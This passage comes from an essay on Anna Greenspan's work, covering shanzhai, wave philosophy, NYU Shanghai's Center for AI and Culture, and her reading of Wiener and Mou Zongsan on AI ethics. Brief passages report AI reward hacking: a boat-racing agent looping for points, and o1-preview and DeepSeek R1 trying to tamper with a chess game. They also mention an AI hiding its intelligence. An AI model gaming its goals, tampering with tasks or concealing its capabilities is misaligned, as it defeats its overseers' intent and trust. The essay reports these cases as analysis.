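Greenspan and Suzanne Livingston, her co-author from the CCRU, developed a much bolder theory based on the same factories in their essay "Future Mutation". It first came out around 2014 and is now in Land, Livingston and Greenspan's *Visions of Futures Past* (2024). The essay begins in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics district, where shoppers can buy a "Motopola" or a "Nikia", and then turns to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). The novel's hero finds a country that gave up machinery centuries earlier because a book warned that machines were evolving.

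This fictional book's author answers the objection that machines cannot be a form of life because they do not reproduce. He points out that many plants need insects to reproduce, yet we still say they have a reproductive system. In the same way, he argues, machines reproduce through the people who build them. Livingston and Greenspan write that we are to machines as a bee is to a clover. They also draw on the philosopher Henri Bergson, who thought evolution follows no plan and keeps producing new forms. Similarly, a shanzhai phone that departs far enough from the original becomes something new.

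The bee is a good image of dependence but not of control. A bee doesn't know it is pollinating anything, whereas the owner of a phone factory decides what to make and can stop. Adrian Bowyer, who started a project to build 3D printers that make their own parts, makes nearly the same point in a passage that Livingston and Greenspan quote. He writes that every mutation in his printers comes from the analytical thought of a user. They answer that he underestimates how lively the designs will become, but they give no example of a printer that redesigned itself. They also expected every home to have a 3D printer soon, and most homes still don't have one.

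They also return to Bill Joy, and this time they discuss his wish to give up some research. They find his warnings haunting, mainly because he noticed how few people were worried, but think his appeals for global controls "ultimately implausible". They write that people fear change but long to evolve. By Joy's reasoning, that longing is a reason to worry more, since it can endanger the people who have it.

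Greenspan's work with Land after Warwick was mostly about Shanghai, where he had also moved. After their 2008 city guide, they joined a public conversation about the future at the city's Minsheng Museum in 2012 and wrote "Neomodern Shanghai and the Art of Abstraction" for the magazine *Flash Art* in 2016. Land turned a 2012 talk to the Shanghai Studies Society into *Templexity*, in which he calls cities time machines. He wrote it alone, though the 2024 volume pairs it with "Future Mutation".

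From 2012, Land was also a leading writer in neoreaction, a movement that rejects democracy and equality. Greenspan does not discuss these politics in "The Power of Spectacle" or "Future Mutation", and writing with him about art and cities does not show that she shares them.

### Media as waves

As builders worked on the last of Pudong's super-towers, Greenspan wrote in *Shanghai's Urban Future* that the city's era of science fiction was ending, and asked whether its age of cyberpunk had just begun. She was thinking of William Gibson, whose fiction moved the future from distant planets into cyberspace. Her third book, *China and the Wireless Undertow: Media as Wave Philosophy* (2023), is about wireless technology, an invisible part of the city.

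Phones and routers fill a modern city with electromagnetic waves that pass through people unnoticed. In her summary of *China and the Wireless Undertow*, Greenspan calls these waves an imperceptible environment that surrounds everyone, most of all in China. People there use WeChat for messages and payments and scan QR codes in shops and restaurants, which also makes them easier to watch. She had already written about this in a 2021 article, "QR codes and the sentient city".

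Wave philosophy starts with the medium that communication devices share, rather than with the devices themselves. Greenspan extends the idea well beyond radio. In a description of one of her talks, NYU says her waves range from the slow rhythms of technological and cultural history to the high frequencies of machines.

In *China and the Wireless Wave*, a 2019 chapter published by Urbanomic, Greenspan compares the telegraph with the mobile phone. Foreign companies brought the telegraph to China, where many people saw it as an "alien invader". In the 1860s and 1870s, officials obstructed the lines and villagers pulled down poles. By the time communication went wireless, she says, China was deeply involved in the new technology. She dates this shift to the 1980s, when the first mobile networks appeared just as China was opening its economy.

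The comparison holds for mobile phones but not for wireless in general. Guglielmo Marconi was sending radio signals in the 1890s, when China had little part in the industry. China's hostility to the telegraph also didn't last, since the imperial government opened its own line from Shanghai to Tianjin in 1881.

Greenspan interprets all this through three modern Chinese thinkers. The earliest, Tan Sitong, was a reformer whom the government executed in 1898, when he was 33. He had read about the ether, which physicists then believed carried light and electricity, and he linked it with *ren*, the Confucian virtue of humaneness. For Tan, *ren* connects everything in the universe, much as nerves connect the parts of a body. Physicists later gave up the ether, but Tan's idea that everything is connected would naturally interest someone writing about wireless.

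The other two, Xiong Shili (1885–1968) and his student Mou Zongsan (1909–1995), belong to New Confucianism. This twentieth-century movement rebuilt Confucian thought in dialogue with Western philosophy, at a time when many Chinese intellectuals blamed Confucius for their country's weakness. Xiong compared reality to the ocean and the things we experience to its waves. The waves differ, but they are all water, and the ocean does not exist apart from them.

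Mou approached the same problem through Kant, whose three *Critiques* he translated into Chinese. Kant held that we know things only as they appear to us, not as they are in themselves. Knowing them directly would require what he called intellectual intuition, which he thought only a divine mind could have. Mou replied that people can have it too, through moral life. Mencius, an early Confucian, said that anyone who sees a child about to fall into a well feels alarm before any calculation. For Mou, such a response comes from a mind not confined to appearances. He thought the same mind can also limit itself to take the detached view that science needs, so moral insight and scientific knowledge have a common source.

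Xiong and Mou have an obvious appeal for a reader of Kant like Greenspan, because they connect the hidden and the visible, which Kant had kept apart. A wireless city contains both, but its radio waves are hidden in a different sense from Kant's things in themselves. Engineers can measure a wave's frequency and strength, so Kant would count it as an appearance, like anything else in physics, and Mou's moral intuition would reveal nothing about it.

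The word "wave" raises a similar difficulty. Physicists have one set of equations for radio at every frequency, but no such equations cover the spread of an industry or the rise of China, which do not repeat at any fixed rate. Judith Williamson accused the CCRU of using science as a store of metaphors, and the criticism partly applies here too. Still, the metaphor suits Greenspan's subject well because it lets her treat the phone factories of Shenzhen, the signals in the air and people's habit of scanning QR codes as parts of one environment, which they are for anyone who lives there.

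## What does she say about artificial intelligence?

Greenspan's reading of Mou Zongsan also led her to AI ethics. In September 2019 she gave a talk called "Mou Zongsan and AI Ethics" at an NYU Shanghai workshop on AI and culture. Two years later the university opened a center for the subject, and in 2025 she published a chapter on Mou and AI in a book she edited with colleagues from the center.

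### The Center for AI and Culture

NYU Shanghai launched its Center for AI and Culture on 22 October 2021. (Greenspan's CV gives 29 October, the date of NYU Shanghai's news report.) The university named Greenspan and Bogna Konior as co-directors alongside Bratton. Greenspan called the university "the perfect place to launch the Center" because it allowed a global conversation centred on China. The guest at the launch was Chen Qiufan, a Chinese science-fiction writer who had just published *AI 2041*, a mix of fiction and nonfiction written with Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China.

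She also hoped to build links beyond Interactive Media Arts, where the work began. That has only partly happened. The NYU Shanghai Center for AI and Culture lists 16 faculty affiliates, and 11 of them are still in that programme. The others include a computer scientist and the philosopher Brad Weslake.

In a short signed description of the NYU Shanghai Center for AI and Culture, Greenspan says it studies the philosophical and cultural implications of AI. Its researchers think most discussion of AI assumes a secular, humanist outlook, so one of their themes is religion, from Buddhist metaphysics to the magical beliefs of engineers who worked on electromagnetism. Another is intimacy, including people's attachments to AI companions. A third is what the Center calls the "sentient city", in contrast to the "smart city" of central planning and surveillance. The researchers hold that cities could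 sense and respond long before anyone put computers in them.

The Center's *Events* page shows what this means in practice. In November 2025 William Morgan led a session on prediction and artificial experience, and Jenn Leung spoke about biocomputing and simulations of large crowds. In December students presented podcasts about their everyday dealings with AI. In April 2026 Moisés Horta Valenzuela explained how Mesoamerican divination could replace the text prompt as a way of making sound with AI, and a week later Júlia Irion Martins tried to define "AI slop". In October 2026 the Center and two partners, one of them at the University of Michigan, held a two-day gathering on technology, aesthetics and Sinofuturism.

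### *Machine Decision Is Not Final*

The three co-directors were already planning a book when the Center opened. Urbanomic published it in September 2025 as *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, with the writer Amy Ireland as a fourth editor. Its 24 contributors include philosophers, artists and science-fiction writers. Two of them, Steve Goodman and Suzanne Livingston, had been in the CCRU with Greenspan.

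According to *Machine Decision is Not Final* (Urbanomic, 2025), its editors "do not wish to distil a single 'Chinese' philosophy of artificial intelligence". They claim that nobody can understand AI properly from one part of the world alone. The publisher's description does not explain the title. The plainest reading is that a person can still overrule a machine, though the title also fits the editors' view that the future of AI is unsettled.

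The editors start from a problem of translation. The Chinese for artificial intelligence is *rengong zhineng*, and they named the first part of the book after *rengong* and the last part after *zhineng*. The anthropologist Shuang Frost explains in her chapter that *rengong* means "human-made" and doesn't suggest something fake or alien, as "artificial" does in English. It can also mean manual labour, so Chinese engineers joke that AI is all *rengong* and no *zhineng*, since so much of it depends on people labelling data by hand.

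It is harder to show that China has had its own kind of AI. Textbooks have begun to treat the cybernetics of Qian Xuesen, a leading weapons scientist, as a separate part of AI's history. One contributor, Bo An, warns in *Between the Human and the Machinic* against assuming either that Qian is important to that history or that several AI histories exist.

The editors are also careful about the popular claim that Chinese traditions make people comfortable with intelligent machines. An excerpt that Big Think (2025) published under all four names gives evidence on both sides. The *Zhuangzi* warns against "clever machines", while Buddhists took up printing early and now use robot monks. Some Confucian philosophers would count AIs among the creatures people can have friendly relations with. The excerpt also warns that talk of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese thought can serve business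 and national ambitions.

Greenspan wrote or co-wrote four contributions. She wrote "Cultivating Intelligence" alone, the introduction with Konior, "The Governance of Habitability" with Konior and the philosopher Lukáš Likavčan, and "Sinofuturism and AI" with Goodman and the artist Lawrence Lek.

### From Wiener to Mou Zongsan

Before the book came out, Urbanomic released part of this chapter, under the title of her 2019 talk, in a set of extracts called *China and AI*. Greenspan begins with Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics. His last book, *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), developed from lectures at Yale and a philosophy seminar near Paris, according to The Marginalian (2019). A golem is a figure in Jewish legend, usually made of clay, that its maker brings to life as a servant.

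Wiener thought people had begun to regard cybernetics as their ancestors had regarded sorcery. He saw a real likeness, because magic gives people what they ask for, not what they meant or should have asked for. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a young magician orders a broom to do his chores and cannot stop it from flooding the house. In the horror story "The Monkey's Paw", a poor family wishes for money and receives it as compensation for their son's death. They wish him back, and he returns as a ghost. Wiener expected game-playing machines to behave in the same way. A machine told to win would do so, ignoring everything except victory under the rules.

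In a footnote, Greenspan mentions an essay in which Mark Fisher, another CCRU member, finds this literalness in the millennium bug. The bug is a good example because a computer that read "00" as 1900 was following its instructions exactly.

Greenspan then places Wiener's stories, which she says are about discipline and restraint, in the tradition of the Abrahamic religions (Judaism, Christianity and Islam). Adam and Eve gain knowledge by eating the fruit that God has forbidden, so knowledge is linked with disobedience from the beginning. People who think of knowledge this way have to worry about controlling any intelligent being they make. Greenspan writes that for Wiener this dilemma is "a feature, not a bug" of monotheism.

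She then asks what would happen to AI ethics under "an altogether different cosmological approach". Here she follows the philosopher Yuk Hui, who argues that technology is not one universal thing and that different cultures have understood it through different views of the cosmos.

The extract ends with the question, but the chapter's title suggests how she might answer it. "Cultivation" is the usual English word for the Confucian practice of working to become a better person. In Genesis the moral rule is a creator's order, whereas Mou thinks moral response comes from within. In his account, the moral mind limits itself in order to gain scientific knowledge, so knowledge does not start with breaking a command.

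Gabriella Stanchina, who writes on Mou and Western philosophy, compares this with *tzimtzum*, the idea in Jewish mysticism that God withdrew to make room for the world, so that finite beings could exist on their own. Mou's moral mind also holds back, but to learn the details of the world and take them into its own action. Someone who applied this to AI might say the task is to develop intelligence well, and that it was a mistake to picture it as a servant who might rebel.

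But Mou was writing about people, and he gives no reason to think that a machine would feel the alarm of someone who sees a child about to fall into a well. Perhaps the people who build and use machines should cultivate themselves instead. That is sensible advice, but a kind and thoughtful engineer can still give a machine the wrong goal, which is what worried Wiener.

### Does the problem depend on religion?

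There is a simpler explanation than Genesis for why machines behave literally. An engineer gives a program a score to raise, but the score leaves out some of what the engineer wants, so the program raises it in an unintended way. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It circled a lagoon endlessly, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and never finished the race. The program had learned only from the game, so it could not have picked up a religious idea of obedience.

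Language models are trained on scripture and fairy tales, along with much else, so they are a less clean test, but they behave similarly. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American group that studies risks from AI, told several models to win at chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o1-preview and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sometimes tried to tamper with the game instead of playing better, which closely resembles Wiener's example.

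The stories are not very Abrahamic either. Goethe's plot goes back to Lucian, a second-century pagan satirist who set it in Egypt. In "The Monkey's Paw", an Indian fakir cast the spell to show that fate rules people's lives. King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat, is Greek. China also has a story of an unruly machine. In the *Liezi*, a Daoist text, a craftsman shows a king an artificial man that sings and dances, and the king is furious when it winks at his concubines.

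Greenspan treats both Wiener's fear and the story of Eden as problems of control, but they call for different remedies. Adam and Eve disobey an order they understand, while the enchanted broom floods the house because it keeps obeying. Better discipline might help with a rebel, but it would only make the broom carry out its order more thoroughly.

She could accept all this and still make the narrower claim that religion affects how people respond when a machine goes wrong. They may see a rebellion to put down or a badly brought-up pupil. This is plausible, and others have made similar arguments. Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, uses Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism to help explain why some Chinese philosophers are less alarmed about AI than Western ones.

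But it is easy to find exceptions to broad contrasts like this. The Berggruen Institute's *Confucian Commonsense Meets the AI Revolution* traces Western fear of technology to a belief in fixed laws laid down by God, and cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil as someone who stokes it, yet Kurzweil was looking forward to the singularity, when he expected technological change to become explosively fast. The Chinese are not all calm either. In the Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, discuss a government and research community that know about the risks and are working on them.

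Greenspan asks a good question about why people describe AI in terms of masters and servants. On the evidence so far, though, describing AI differently would not stop a program from doing what raises its score.

### Gardens and artifice

Greenspan's garden project, the "Nature of Artifice", is also connected with AI through a research theme at the NYU Shanghai Center for AI and Culture. The researchers want to understand what "artificial" means by studying imitation, control and co-creation in things that are partly natural and partly made. Their examples include water-driven automata, living materials and "thinking rocks", and they give special attention to garden traditions.

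A garden is a useful comparison for modern AI. Gardeners choose the plants, water them and cut them back, but do not design each leaf. Similarly, engineers choose a neural network's data and training method, but do not write the millions or billions of numbers inside it and often cannot say what a particular one does. The comparison works less well for responsibility, because plants grew long before anyone gardened, whereas people choose the target that every step of a network's training pushes it towards.

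### Sinofuturism and its critics

Sinofuturism is the idea, held by some writers and criticised by others, that China stands for or arrives from the future. Land wrote in 1994 that "Neo-China arrives from the future". In that line, as in the CCRU's stronger idea of hyperstition, the future acts on the present. A few years later, Goodman used the word "Sinofuturism" in a Warwick philosophy journal to describe a "darkside cartography of the turbulent rise of East Asia".

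Lek, a London artist of Malaysian-Chinese descent, made the connection with AI. He had talked about the subject with Goodman, and in 2016 he released a video essay, *Sinofuturism (1839–2046 AD)*. It centres on seven stereotypes of Chinese society, which LS:N Global's *Chi-fi* lists as computing, copying, gaming, studying, addiction, labour and gambling. Lek embraces the stereotypes instead of denying them, and suggests that China's development is itself a form of artificial intelligence. Like a machine-learning system, his Sinofuturism takes in huge amounts of data and copies everything, regardless of who made it.

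Greenspan held a screening and discussion with both men at a Shanghai club in November 2017. Ten days later she hosted Lek there again to show *Geomancer*, his film about an AI that wants to be an artist. "Sinofuturism and AI", their chapter in the 2025 book, followed years of such exchanges.

Lek's comparison works well as satire because people often say the same things about China and AI, such as that they only imitate and will take everyone's jobs. But it describes China poorly, as Greenspan's own work on shanzhai helps to show. The phone makers she studied were people making business decisions, not parts of a single mind called "China" that was learning.

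Gabriele de Seta, a media researcher, attacked the idea of Sinofuturism in "Sinofuturism as Inverse Orientalism" (2020). Orientalism, in the literary critic Edward Said's sense, is the Western habit of treating Asia as exotic and backward. De Seta thinks Sinofuturists still treat China as exotic, but place it ahead of the West instead of behind it. Lina Deng, in *China-pilled Fever Dreams and Non-linear Temporality*, quotes him as saying that the idea "posits some sort of equivalence between China and the future". Both views place people in China outside the present that everyone else shares. De Seta calls this the "denial of coevalness", a phrase from the anthropologist Johannes Fabian.

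Herold adds in *China's Sonic Fictions* that Sinofuturism began as a Western projection, whereas Afrofuturism gave Black artists a way to reclaim a future that others had denied them. She found that electronic musicians in China had little use for Sinofuturism. Warmchainss, a DJ from Shenzhen, told Herold that she had dropped all ideas of futurism since a high-tech identity was imposed on the city. Herold describes Greenspan's campus as a hub for old CCRU networks, but does not criticise Greenspan's writing.

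De Seta's objection applies less to Greenspan than to Land. In *Shanghai Future* she rejected the idea that countries are ahead or behind on a single line of progress, and much of her research has been about what vendors and manufacturers were doing at the time. But she went to Asia looking for the future, and has kept describing it in those terms. A conversation she published with three other writers in 2016 has a title about the future arriving early in Palo Alto, although "it's already tomorrow in Asia". The joke relies on the time difference between two places that share the same present.

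Her chapter with Goodman and Lek appears in the same part of *Machine Decision Is Not Final* as "Technologies of Clairvoyance", a chapter by De Seta, one of the critics. Her CV lists a forthcoming chapter, "Sinofuturism as Wave Ontology", so she apparently wants to rework the idea with her philosophy of waves.

### Extinction, alignment and regulation

Greenspan has made no known statement on whether AI could cause human extinction, on technical alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or on how governments should regulate AI. Wiener's warning is an early account of why alignment is difficult, but in the extract she uses it to raise a question about religion and does not discuss technical solutions. Her comments on Bill Joy's warnings, the first from 2000 and the second from around 2014, come closer to discussing catastrophe, but she did not estimate the danger.

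Greenspan's co-editor, Konior, points out in her chapter "The Dark Forest Theory of Intelligence" that philosophers have usually imagined an intelligent computer showing what it can do. She asks why it would reveal its intelligence at all, a problem that safety researchers also study. Greenspan has not said whether she shares Konior's concern.

On 23 April 2026 she hosted a seminar that was effectively about alignment, though it wasn't called that. NYU Shanghai's *Soul of the Machine?* (2026) announced a discussion of Claude's constitution by five of her colleagues, including Konior and Weslake. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, had released the document that January, and Trajectory Labs' *AI Safety Thursday* describes it as intended to govern the model's behaviour. In the constitution, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement in Claude to imposing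 strict rules. It also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, in case training has gone wrong without anyone noticing. The company evidently thinks cultivation still needs some control because of possible error, a reason unrelated to Eden.

The closest thing to a statement on AI regulation from Greenspan is an unsigned passage, headed "Truly Open AI", on the website of the NYU Shanghai Center for AI and Culture. The Center lists "regulatory gatekeeping" and corporate secrecy among the barriers that limit what AI might become, and says its researchers work with open-source communities to explore "feral, untamed" alternatives. As director, Greenspan presumably accepts the general aim, but the passage is too short to show which rules she would change. It also omits the main argument against open models, that anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot take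 it back.
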